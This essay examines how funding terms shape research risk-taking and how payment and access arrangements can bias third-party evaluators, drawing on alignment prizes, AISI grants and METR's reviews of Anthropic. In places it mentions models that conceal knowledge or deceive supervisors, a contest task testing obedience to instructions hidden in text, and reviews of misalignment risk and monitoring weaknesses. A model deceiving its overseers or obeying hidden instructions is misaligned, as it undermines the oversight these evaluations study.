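A grant can pay for work nobody else would have funded and still produce a dull result if its terms lead the researcher to choose a safe project. A new way to tell whether an AI model is hiding information would be very valuable, but any particular attempt to find one will probably fail, so a researcher who has to show progress within a year has a good reason not to try.

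### A safe method and an untried one

Suppose a researcher has two years and can use one method each year. The familiar method succeeds half the time. The new one has a 40% chance of always working and a 60% chance of never working, and a year's trial will show which. If she uses the familiar method twice, she can expect one success over the two years. If she tries the new one first, she can expect 0.4 successes in the first year. In the second year she keeps the new method if it worked and goes back to the familiar one if it didn't, which gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.7. The total is 1.1, so the new method is worth trying even though it is less likely to succeed in the first year.

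Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, works out when this is true in general. Let p be the familiar method's chance of success, q the new method's chance on the first try, and s its chance once it has succeeded. Trying the new method first gives more successes on average if

q > p / (1 + s − p).

With p at 0.5 and s at 1, q has to be above 1/3. This threshold would be lower if the researcher had more years to use what she learned, or colleagues who could use it too.

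The funder sees only the results, so it can base payment only on them. Suppose the new method takes extra effort that the researcher values at $2,000. If the funder pays $10,000 for each success, she can expect $10,000 from playing safe and $9,000 from trying the new method ($11,000 minus the $2,000), so she plays safe. If the funder instead pays nothing for a success in the first year and $20,000 for one in the second, playing safe still brings her $10,000, but the new method now brings $12,000 after subtracting the $2,000. She loses no payment if she fails in the first year, and what she learns from the failure improves her chance of being paid in the second.

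Manso shows that paying for an early failure can make sense if it is better evidence than two successes that the researcher tried a new method. In the example, two successes are the better evidence, because they happen 40% of the time with the new method and 25% with the familiar one, while a first-year failure happens 60% of the time with the new method and 50% with the familiar one. In either case, a researcher who fails and then succeeds should earn more than one who succeeds and then fails.

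A funder that can promise only one year at a time will find this hard to arrange. If it pays for success this year, researchers have a reason to prefer the familiar method, and if it pays for failure, they have a reason to do nothing. If the new method takes enough effort, no series of short contracts will persuade a researcher to try it. The threat of losing the grant makes both idleness and experiments riskier. If the funder in the example paid $10,000 per success and dropped anyone who failed in the first year, the familiar method would be worth $7,500 to the researcher and the new one $6,000, a wider gap than before.

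Holmstrom and Milgrom proposed paying a fixed salary for work that is hard to measure. A fixed salary doesn't penalize failure, but in Manso's model it gives people no reason to look hard for something better.

### The lemonade stand experiment

Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested these ideas at Harvard Business School by having each participant run a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In a letter to each participant, the previous manager described a recipe and price that worked well in the business district and admitted that he had never tried selling anywhere else. Participants could fine-tune this strategy or search for a better one. The most profitable choice was to move to the school and change nearly everything about the lemonade.

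| Pay | Share of first ten rounds spent away from the business district | Ended at the school | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% | 102 francs |
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 51% | 40% | 96 francs |
| Half the profits from the last ten rounds | 82% | Over 80% | 111 francs |

Participants whose pay depended only on the last ten rounds explored most and made the most profit, although they were paid less on average than the other two groups. Those on a fixed wage put in less effort. They spent 24 seconds on each decision, against about 30 in the other groups, and fewer of them kept careful notes. The difference between the fixed wage and the ordinary profit share is less certain, since a gap such as 60% versus 40% would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

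Two more groups also earned half the profits from the last ten rounds, but the experiment would end early for anyone who made less than 800 francs in the first ten. Participants could reach that total without leaving the business district, and many seem to have chosen to stay there. The share of early rounds spent elsewhere fell from 82% to 47%, or to 59% in the group that would receive 250 francs if the experiment ended early. Among participants who reached 800 francs, 45% of those without this severance pay ended at the school, compared with 65% of those with it. The benefit of severance pay is less clear when Ederer and Manso compare everyone's location at the halfway point, including participants for whom the experiment was about to end.

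Grant renewals that depend on publications work much like the 800-franc threshold. A funder that can't promise renewal could instead offer six months of funding to wind down, which would make researchers less afraid of a failed project.

The pay scheme might also have acted as a hint, as Bénabou and Tirole's theory that incentives convey information suggests. Someone who earns nothing for the first ten rounds may guess that she is supposed to experiment. Ederer and Manso therefore showed another group both profit-sharing schemes and had each person roll a die to decide which one applied. Of those who got the delayed reward, 69% still ended at the school.

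The experiment lasted about an hour and paid participants $24 on average. Its designers made sure that there was something better to find, but exploration is less rewarding in a field where most new ideas are worse than the old ones. Researchers in Shanghai and Singapore registered a repeat of the experiment, *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”*, which was due to finish in April 2026.

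### Biologists with time to fail

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third, knowing that his funding would end if it produced no results. Four years later the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice", and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

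Stories about scientists who took risks with a grant and succeeded leave out those who failed. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso looked for a fairer comparison in *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), which studied 73 biologists appointed between 1993 and 1995 by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a wealthy American research charity. The institute usually appoints people for five years and renews them at least once. It lets them change direction freely, gives them detailed criticism from eminent scientists, and keeps paying for two years if it decides to drop them. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a specific project, and a scientist who has failed will struggle to renew it.

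The comparison group was 393 biologists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but still depended largely on NIH funding. Azoulay and colleagues estimated each scientist's chance of a Howard Hughes appointment from earlier highly cited papers, funding, career stage, sex and type of laboratory. They gave more weight to prize winners with a higher chance, so one with a 50% chance counted four times as much as one with a 20% chance. They left out four Howard Hughes scientists whose records were too good to match, and 45 prize winners with very little chance of appointment. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, so that lasting differences in talent would cancel out.

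The appointment raised the number of papers by 39%, the number among the most cited 5% in the life sciences by 55%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 97%. In a simpler comparison, the Howard Hughes scientists also had 35% more flops, meaning papers that were cited less than anything they had published before. They moved further from their old topics too. The flops are some of the study's best evidence that the appointment itself changed the research, because a charity that merely picked brilliant people should have got more successes without more failures.

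The two groups' results were similar for the first three years, and the Howard Hughes scientists did better only after four or five years. A funder that checked at the end of a three-year grant would have seen no benefit. The institute seems to have understood this delay. It dropped about 16% of its scientists at the first review and 28% of the rest at the second, and their recent record clearly affected the decision only at the second review.

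The weighting can't correct for anything the researchers couldn't observe, and the selection panels may have been good at spotting people who were about to do something bold. The Howard Hughes scientists also had lavish budgets, and published no more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH money. Their laboratories may have attracted more adventurous students. Nintil's *HHMI and NIH*, a critical blog post, says the effect may be too good to be true and doubts that the model would work beyond a narrow elite. Azoulay and colleagues also say it is unclear how easily the programme could be expanded. Even if the programme caused the whole improvement, nobody can tell how much came from the longer funding, the freedom, the criticism or the money.

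### Three contests in alignment research

A prize does only half of what Manso recommends, because it rewards success but doesn't fund the attempt. An entrant without other income therefore bears the whole cost of failing. The early alignment contests show some of the consequences.

| Contest | Entries | Awards | Money paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, late 2017 | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
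| AI Alignment Prize, January to April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| AI Alignment Prize, April to June 2018 | From 12 people | 2 | $10,000 |
| AI Alignment Prize, July to December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge, 2022 | 197 | 32 prizes, 24 honourable mentions | $274,000 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize, 2022 | 99 | 11 | Under half of the $250,000 on offer |

Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran the AI Alignment Prize with money from Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. It accepted any technical, philosophical or strategic idea about alignment recently posted in public. In *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, the three judges called the first round a success in quantity and quality, and they raised the prize money from the planned $5,000 to $15,000. A year later, *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* said that the prize had stimulated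 a lot of good work but wasn't worth continuing in its current form, because fewer people entered each time. The number of entrants fell less than the table suggests, because early entrants could submit several pieces each, while Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) limited everyone to one in the last round.

The prize did lead to some additional work. Scott Garrabrant, the first winner, had written a fifth of his essay on how targets go wrong and then left it for months. He said he probably wouldn't have finished it without the prize, and that finishing it started him writing in public. He and a colleague soon turned it into a paper. Another researcher said an essay setting out a research agenda would have come much later, or not at all, without the prize.

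But money doesn't explain the number of entries very well. The average payout per entry rose from less than $400 in the first round to $2,000 in the last, while participation fell. One newcomer was confident that the money had nothing to do with the decision to enter, and guessed that the contest was attractive because it suggested that serious researchers wanted to hear from amateurs. Slepnev came to doubt that anyone would do good safety work for a chance at $5,000. He thought a $50,000 prize would mostly attract bad entries.

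Other readers complained that the prizes went to people who would have done the work anyway. One reader who hadn't entered thought that a winning entry would take about a month, and noticed that the winners all seemed to have jobs or funding that left them time for alignment. A winner replied that he had been studying molecule design and had developed his idea in five to ten spare hours a week. Still, the pattern that the reader noticed is roughly what Manso's model predicts. A salary supports a researcher even if she fails, and a prize adds a reward if she succeeds. Someone without a salary has only a chance of being paid for the work.

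One argument for running a prize for years is that people who trusted it to continue might start projects that take six months to develop. The AI Alignment Prize announced each round only when the previous one ended, so nobody could plan on another.

The 2022 contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) was about a much narrower question. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wanted a way to train a model to answer honestly whenever it knows the answer. For every method its staff had thought of, they could describe a case in which the trained model would give bad answers despite knowing better. *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited outsiders to propose better methods, for prizes of $5,000 to $50,000.

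Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* says that the number and quality of the proposals surprised the judges, and that several contained tricks or counterexamples new to them. But most proposals explored approaches the centre had already considered. No prize exceeded $20,000, and the centre published the winning ideas and the counterexamples that defeated them. It was in effect paying for instructive failures, which is close to Manso's advice. One person who wasn't eligible for a prize spent 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have won $15,000. That person didn't think the proposals were real progress on alignment, though writing them was a good way to learn the problem.

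The centre continued with its own approach and later published a paper on an open problem that had become central to that approach. The contest may have been more valuable for finding and training people than for the ideas it produced. It cost $274,000, which is less than the average grant from Britain's AISI now.

The Inverse Scaling Prize was the easiest to judge. NYU's *Announcing The Inverse Scaling Prize* offered a $100,000 grand prize and $150,000 in smaller prizes for important tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, the reverse of what usually happens. One winning task told models to redefine π as 462 and asked for its first digit. Larger models were more likely to incorrectly answer 3. The organisers could run each entry on many models, including some that entrants had no access to, so they would quickly notice a task that failed only on one company's models.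 They also let two winners from the first round improve their tasks for the second.

The organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize awarded 11 third prizes and no first or second prizes. According to *Inverse Scaling Prize second round winners*, the entries were useful tests, but none revealed a robust, major problem that would matter in the long term. The organisers released the data and published the results in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). One winning task tested whether larger models were more likely to follow instructions that a user had hidden in ordinary text. OpenAI's public safety bounty now pays for attacks of this general kind.

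Even this contest's judges seem to have missed a flaw in a winning task about logical deduction. A reader noticed that the right answer always seemed to be "yes", so a model could get full marks without doing any logic. The reader could spot this because the organisers had published the data.

Contests seem to offer the best value when the sponsor can easily check an answer and entrants can find one in their spare time. If a problem takes two years of failed attempts to solve, a contest will mostly reward people who are paid by someone else.

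### Grants and fellowships in 2025 and 2026

After reading comments from people who had entered or considered entering the AI Alignment Prize, Slepnev concluded that beginners needed gradual rewards instead of a competition. He suggested something like a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring. Today's grants and fellowships are closer to that because they pay people before the results are in. The first round of AISI's Alignment Project was open from 30 July to 10 September 2025. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI funded 60 projects in eight countries, about one application in 13, with an average grant of £450,000.

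The winners include mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists. Many of the applicants were probably new to alignment, since the whole field has only about 600 full-time technical workers, but a count of institutions can't show how many were new. The project also provides computing and a team of expert advisers, according to AISI's call for applications. The advisers could help a good deal if they comment on work in progress, because Manso finds that timely feedback is essential to encourage exploration. But six weeks is a short time to invent a project, so a newcomer with no proposal ready would have been at a disadvantage. Most of the projects are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge their results.

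Another AISI scheme, the Challenge Fund, offers £50,000 to £200,000 for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". This condition sensibly addresses the complaint that the AI Alignment Prize rewarded work people had already planned. But every applicant will claim to meet it, and the most persuasive claims will come from the most experienced groups, which could find money elsewhere. AISI could ask applicants what they will do if it rejects them, then check a year later what the rejected applicants did.

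Coefficient Giving is so large that how it usually treats its grantees matters more than the terms of any one grant. A group that expects the foundation to fund it for a decade can take risks on a one-year grant, but a group that fears a change of strategy will play safe even with three years of funding. Feedback is harder for the foundation to provide. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute convenes a panel of leading scientists to question each of its researchers, whereas Coefficient Giving's three technical grantmakers were handling $140 million a year in late 2025. Even if every grant had been $1 million, each grantmaker would have had about 47 grants a year to follow.

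Anthropic and OpenAI both run fellowships in which people try safety research for a few months. A fellow keeps her stipend even if her project fails, but failure may hurt her chances of being hired afterwards. If she thinks the company will hire the fellows with the most impressive papers, she has little time to produce one, and the sensible choice is a small extension of her supervisor's last project. That may be fine for a beginner, who learns a lot from finishing something, but it is a poor way to find new approaches. A company that wanted bolder projects could tell fellows at the start that a careful account of why an idea failed will count as much as a success, and then hire somebody who wrote one.

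Long grants may matter less in AI than in biology. Breeding a line of mice takes months, while a researcher with good tools can sometimes test an idea on a language model in a week. At that speed, she could fail ten times during a fellowship and still produce a result. AI also changes quickly, and a five-year project planned in 2021 would have missed most of the models that researchers now study. Howard Hughes scientists could drop a project when a better one came along, and that freedom may matter more to alignment researchers than the length of the grant. The exceptions are theoretical work and studies of how people respond to AI over time, which nobody can finish in a few months.

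### What papers, citations and jobs measure

All of this assumes that a funder can recognise success, which is harder in research than in selling lemonade. Papers are the easiest output to count, but a researcher can split one result into three papers, and AI systems now do much of the writing. Cerasoli and colleagues found that incentives predict the quantity of work better than its quality, so a funder that rewards papers should expect more papers and not much else. Scientists at the Howard Hughes institute publish 29 papers on average in five years, but the institute asks for only their best five from that period, so they gain nothing by adding another adequate paper.

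Azoulay and colleagues measured quality by citations, and compared each paper only with others from the same year because older papers have had longer to collect them. This works tolerably in biology, where other laboratories tend to build on findings that hold up. In AI safety, citations mostly reflect how many people work on the same thing. A technique that also makes chatbots more pleasant to use will collect thousands of citations from people who build products. A paper showing that a popular safety method doesn't work could be the most useful of the year, yet researchers may respond by dropping the method without citing the paper.

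The jobs that fellows get afterwards are a better measure of a training programme than of the research done in it. If 40 of 100 fellows join the company that ran the fellowship, some of them may have done superb research. Others may have been hired because they were easy to work with or good at writing the sort of code the company needs. A fellow who concluded that the company's main safety method was hopeless might have done the best research and received no offer.

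Nobody can yet test alignment research on the more capable systems it is meant for, so judges can only estimate its value. They may favour ideas that resemble their own. The Alignment Research Center's staff could tell that most proposals overlapped with their earlier thinking, but they might have mistaken an unfamiliar idea for a confused one.

A funder could learn more from some checks than from a count. It could pay another team to repeat the main result on models released after the paper. It could plant a fault in a model and see whether a detection method finds it. After three years, it could ask several experts, who don't know who funded which projects, to name any project that changed how they work. A £20,000 test of the main claim of a £450,000 project would cost less than 5% of the grant.

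### Comparing applicants on either side of the line

The fairest way to test the effect of a grant, as with a fellowship, is to compare people who narrowly won one with people who narrowly missed. Azoulay and colleagues couldn't do this for Howard Hughes scientists because they had no information on the runners-up and the panels gave letter grades instead of scores. Alignment funders can avoid both problems if they start scoring applicants numerically and keeping records on the runners-up now.

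AISI, for instance, could rank its applicants and follow those in places 41 to 80, of whom the first 20 got grants and the other 20 didn't. Suppose that after three years independent experts judge that eight of the funded group and five of the others have produced something useful. The grants may have helped, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time even if they hadn't. To detect such a difference reliably, AISI would need about 150 people in each group. That would take seven or eight rounds, or a few years if several funders pooled their records.

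Many applicants who narrowly miss one grant will find another, so the study would have to record all of their funding. Otherwise the grant could look useless only because another funder had supported the rejected applicants. The comparison also can't show how the grant affects the strongest applicants, who are never near the cutoff. If the funder thinks it can't distinguish the applicant ranked 55th from the one ranked 65th, it could choose among the applicants in that range by lottery, which would be fairer to them and make the result easier to trust.

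This would show whether the money helps, but not which terms are best. A funder would have to vary the terms to find that out. It could choose 60 researchers, promise half of them three years of support, and offer the other half the same yearly amount with a review every 12 months. The researchers would need to know their terms before they chose a project, since the terms are supposed to change that choice. The funder should also decide in advance to wait at least five years before comparing the groups, and to count failures as well as successes.

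## When the company under evaluation pays the evaluator

Independent checks help only if the checker is free to report a bad result. An AI company that has an outside body test its model has a strong interest in the result, and it usually controls most of the arrangement. It chooses the evaluator, agrees with it on what to test and for how long, and pays a fee or provides access to the model. It sees the draft report so that it can correct mistakes and protect its secrets, but it can also argue about the wording. Afterwards, it decides whether to invite the evaluator back.

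Nobody has to make a threat at any of these steps, because the evaluator knows that there will be another model in a few months and that other groups would like to test it.

### What softening a report is worth

Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 a year in profit from one client and hopes to keep it for five more years, which makes the future work worth $1 million. If the evaluator reports an alarming finding plainly, its chance of keeping the client falls from 90% to 60%, an expected loss of $300,000. Softening a few sentences avoids that loss but carries a 5% chance of being found out later. The scandal would cost $4 million in other business, so the expected loss is $200,000. The evaluator therefore comes out $100,000 ahead, on average, by softening the report.

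In general, an evaluator that cares only about money will soften the report if

dF > qL,

where d is the drop in the chance of renewal, F is the value of future work, q is the chance of exposure and L is the loss if it happens. The fee for the current report doesn't appear, because the evaluator gets it either way. A promise that payment won't depend on the result is worth having, but it leaves this calculation unchanged.

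Reputation works through L, and how much it matters depends on who the evaluator's other customers are. Governments and insurers want accurate reports, so they would leave an evaluator exposed as lenient. If the other customers are all AI companies, a reputation for leniency might even attract business. The chance of exposure, q, may also be low in AI, because a danger that an evaluator plays down may not appear for years, or may appear in a later model that nobody connects with the report.

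An evaluator that charges nothing still has an F if it needs the company's permission to do its work. If it lost access to the newest models, its staff might still have their salaries but very little to study.

Bias can arise even if every evaluator is honest. If three careful groups each had an independent 20% chance of missing a certain danger, a company that could commission all three and publish only a favourable report would have a 49% chance of getting one (1 − 0.8³). A company could also do this less blatantly, by noticing over the years whose tests find the least and continuing to hire that group.

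### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on changing these terms took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that requires many polluting plants to submit environmental audits. The plants traditionally chose and paid their own auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years, randomly assigning about half of 473 plants to it.

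At those plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, so the owner neither chose nor paid them. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated about a fifth of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched these re-checks. The other plants went on hiring their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney smoke, when the true figure was 59%. They tended to report readings just below the limit, which suggests they were choosing numbers that would let the plants pass.

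Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report that a plant met a standard it was breaking. Harvard Business School's summary for managers reverses the comparison and describes auditors chosen by the factory as 80% more likely to give a falsely rosy picture, which greatly understates the effect. If false passes fall by 80%, from 25 in 100 to five in 100, the old system produced five times as many as the new one.

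Pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, so the average plant under the new system was cleaner than about 58% of plants under the old one. The worst polluters made the biggest reductions. This result is important in its own right because the regulator could easily have ignored the better reports.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully at the plants that hadn't hired it. The improvement therefore came from the same auditors responding to different incentives, not from honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

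Half the plants got the whole package and the rest got none of it, so the experiment can't show which part mattered most. Random assignment and the central pool bring d close to zero, since the plant no longer decides who returns, and re-checks raise q. Either change might have been enough on its own. But a fixed fee with no re-checks could also have produced auditors who never visited the chimney, since it removes the reason to lie without adding a reason to measure. Extra pay for accuracy began only in the second year, so comparing the two years gives a hint of its effect, but by then auditors had also had a year to learn that the re-checks were real.

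The result only partly applies to AI evaluation. A second engineer can repeat a dust measurement within weeks and compare it with a legal limit. No such limit exists for how likely a model is to deceive its users, and two honest evaluators may disagree about what the same transcript means. This makes it easier for an evaluator to be generous to the company without writing anything false.

### Bond ratings and drug trials

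Bond ratings offer a case in which little changed except the payer. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's until 1974, when it too began to charge issuers. Its ratings then rose to the same level as Moody's.

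The rise in ratings came in bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker finances, where the agency or the issuer had most to gain, so a general change of mood on Wall Street is a poor explanation. Still, this evidence comes from one agency's switch to charging issuers. A higher rating also isn't necessarily less accurate, since Standard & Poor's may have been too strict when investors were paying.

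Drug research has far more data on the same question. Lundh and colleagues (2017) pooled 75 papers in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer of a drug or medical device were 1.27 times as likely as others to report results in its favour, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. If half of independent studies had favourable results and half had favourable conclusions, the figures for sponsored studies would be about 64% and 67%.

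The extra favourable conclusions suggest that some sponsored researchers wrote up their results generously. More worryingly, the sponsored studies did no worse on the usual quality checks, such as whether researchers assigned patients at random. The bias may have come from the choice of a weak rival drug or an unhelpful dose, or from companies leaving disappointing trials unpublished. Companies may also sponsor the products most likely to work, which would explain part of the gap without any bias.

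An AI company can shape a result in similar ways without editing the report. It could give testers four days instead of four weeks, or a version of the model that refuses to answer their questions. Every sentence of the report could then be accurate and still leave readers too confident. This is a narrower form of the influence that industry money may have on which topics researchers study.

### Who pays AI evaluators

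METR takes no money from AI companies. It is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals, and also gets money from Britain's AISI and a small contract with the European AI Office. But it uses a significant amount of free computing from the companies, provided as tokens, the units in which they charge for using a model.

METR's rules on donations have become stricter. In an earlier post, its founder, writing as elizabethbarnes, described limits that excluded donations from senior decision-makers at AI companies and kept those from other staff below half of METR's funding. METR now refuses any gift made or directed by an employee of a leading AI company. This may cost it a lot of money if Anthropic's staff give away as much as they have pledged.

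A rich donor could replace free tokens, so evaluators probably depend on companies more for access, which is harder to replace. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models since 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer, including every report on an OpenAI or Anthropic model. The three without company involvement covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

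METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a pilot study of the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In the report, METR admits that its reliance on relationships with these companies shaped the process, and that it left out some unflattering claims. This is some of the most direct evidence that an AI evaluator's candour depends on its terms with the companies it evaluates. No company was paying METR, so the pressure must have come through access and goodwill.

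Other evaluators do take money. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it offers to compensate outside testers, either by paying them directly or by covering the cost of using its models, and that payment never depends on what they find. Its outside testers have included METR, which declines payment, and Apollo Research, a London group that looks for signs that models deceive the people supervising them.

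Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It says that independent evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is an awkward fit for this standard because it also has a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to Accenture's clients. That business is a small part of Accenture's revenue, so losing it wouldn't endanger the firm, but the effect of a harsh report on the partnership might worry the managers who run it.

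Publication rights vary more than funding does. Until recently, Anthropic could veto METR's reviews. Under the terms it announced on 15 October, six METR staff work in its offices with roughly the access of an employee. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't block their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require them to remove some sensitive information. These terms are still much better than those a bounty hunter gets when she signs a secrecy agreement.

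Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. He notes that some METR staff have close friends at AI companies, that METR works from a building that also houses company researchers, and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. He argues that METR might have to withdraw from the work under the rules for financial auditors, which would normally treat an accountant as conflicted if they had lived with or dated someone at the firm being audited.

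He also thinks METR is too small. Its website lists 27 technical staff outside its leadership, fewer than the 30 needed to have six people at each of five companies.

Gyges says METR can't act as an auditor, but *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR hasn't meant to claim that it has audited anything or provides meaningful oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, however, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have legal authority, and a bank can't make them leave.

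### Cash or shares for a company's own risk staff

Most judgements about whether a model is safe to release come from the company's employees, nearly all of whom own shares in it. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a 2024 forum post, calls this an extreme conflict of interest. The shares are likely to lose value if the company stops building and releasing models, so the people who are supposed to warn about risks stand to lose money by doing so. The post proposes paying them the same amount in cash.

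A commenter on the post puts a mid-level researcher's pay at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in shares. After four years at the lower figure, she would have received shares worth over $2 million. If she recommended a delay that lowered the company's value by 5%, she would lose more than $100,000. Someone so well paid could absorb that loss, but it would still penalize her for doing her job.

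The best objection is that a warning is more convincing when the person giving it loses money by doing so. A safety researcher who gives up $100,000 to recommend a delay plainly believes the danger is real, while one who loses nothing might just be cautious or want attention. The reply is that a company should act on the estimate of the risk, not on how much the researcher lost by making it. The person who raised the objection agreed in principle but doubted that real companies have such orderly procedures, and still favored cash.

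Expense is a weaker objection. By the commenter's figures, replacing the shares of a thousand employees would cost roughly $600 million a year, but few of those employees evaluate risk. Replacing the shares of 30 people would cost about $18 million a year, which a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay without much trouble.

Deciding who those 30 people are is harder. Researchers on ordinary teams often notice a problem first, and executives decide what to do about it. A narrow rule would let executives keep their shares, which are the largest holdings. A wide rule would make it awkward for staff to move between safety and product work, because each move would change how the company paid them. Shares in successful companies have also risen enormously, so a cash salary that looked equal at the start could leave safety staff far poorer after a few years than colleagues who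 held shares. Strong researchers might then prefer to work on making models more capable.

Some employees say that their shares barely affect their judgement and that they can do a lot of good by giving the money away. They may be right, but it is hard for them to tell whether their own judgement is affected, and planning to donate the money doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Someone who expects to give $2 million to malaria prevention still has a reason to want the share price to stay high.

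Two other proposals in the discussion are meant to tie pay to being right. One would pay evaluators nothing until events proved their warning correct, and then award a huge prize. That would exclude anyone who needs a salary, much as the early alignment prizes did, and the prize would be hard to collect during a catastrophe. The other is a special share that pays out only if AI turns out safe and hugely beneficial. Somebody would have to judge that, probably many years later, and the holder would meanwhile have a stake in the judgement.

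Paying evaluators in cash doesn't remove their loyalty to the company. A researcher who likes her colleagues and believes her company is the most careful one will find it hard to tell them to stop, however the company pays her. Paying in cash also can't make managers listen to warnings, even impartial ones.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its published risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed three sections of these reports this year.

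| METR's review | Subject | METR's view of the risk | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | AI automating research, February report | Very low | The report's evidence didn't establish this |
| October 2026 | Misaligned models, August report | Low | The report couldn't confidently rule out misalignment |
| November 2026 | AI automating research, August report | Low | The models may already have crossed an early warning threshold |

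Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to be severely and pervasively misaligned without anyone knowing. The report includes Claude's review of the argument, which is hardly an outside opinion because Anthropic develops Claude.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples missing from the public version also led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders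 would think.

This was one of the last reviews on the old terms, under which Anthropic could have vetoed it or cut any part. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic made no cuts, and METR changed some wording and clarified a few points after hearing from the company but did not change its conclusions. The review was fairly quick and was based only on the internal version of the risk report, so METR judged Anthropic's argument without independently inspecting the company.

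The review shows that METR will publish sharp criticism of a company it depends on, and that Anthropic will let it. METR also kept its access despite the criticism. Anthropic had probably seen a draft when it announced the new arrangement, five days before METR published the review.

The review is much weaker evidence of what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use. Calling a report's methods inadequate embarrasses Anthropic, but agreeing that the risk is low lets it carry on, so an evaluator anxious to keep its access might write such a review. A reader might initially think it equally likely that METR is fully independent or that it protects its access. If an independent METR would publish a review like this 80% of the time and one protecting its access would do so 40% of the time, the reader should modestly raise the chance of independence, from one in two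 to two in three.

A company's veto also means the public sees only the reviews it allowed, so the cases that would matter most stay hidden. Because METR charges nothing, its candour doesn't show how a group that depends on fees would behave.

In May, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably disagree with the conclusion of Anthropic's February report if it had only the evidence in that report. The report relied partly on a staff survey with too few respondents and vaguely graded answers, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. Other evidence, including its own tests, convinced METR that the risk was very low.

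November's verdict comes closer to open disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that models from July had crossed a warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself, which is a much less welcome finding for a company than that its survey was too small.

On the same day, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it saw a great deal of private data. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR was free to say so and to describe the gaps. Readers therefore know that METR's conclusions rest on evidence they can't see, but they have to trust its judgement.

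In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues against relying on that kind of trust. She accepts that outsiders must trust evaluators not to lie, but wants outsiders to see enough evidence to judge the hard scientific questions for themselves. Published evidence shows which evaluators are competent and makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. By her standard, METR got better access in the November assessment than it could give its readers.

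### Changing who chooses, pays and checks

Under a pooled-fee system, every AI company would pay into a fund that pays the evaluators. A company that disliked a report could no longer punish the group that wrote it by withholding money. The Gujarat package included a pool, and the history of bond ratings suggests that the source of the fee matters by itself. But if the companies run the fund together, they may all prefer lenient evaluators. A pool also wouldn't help a group like METR, which takes no fees.

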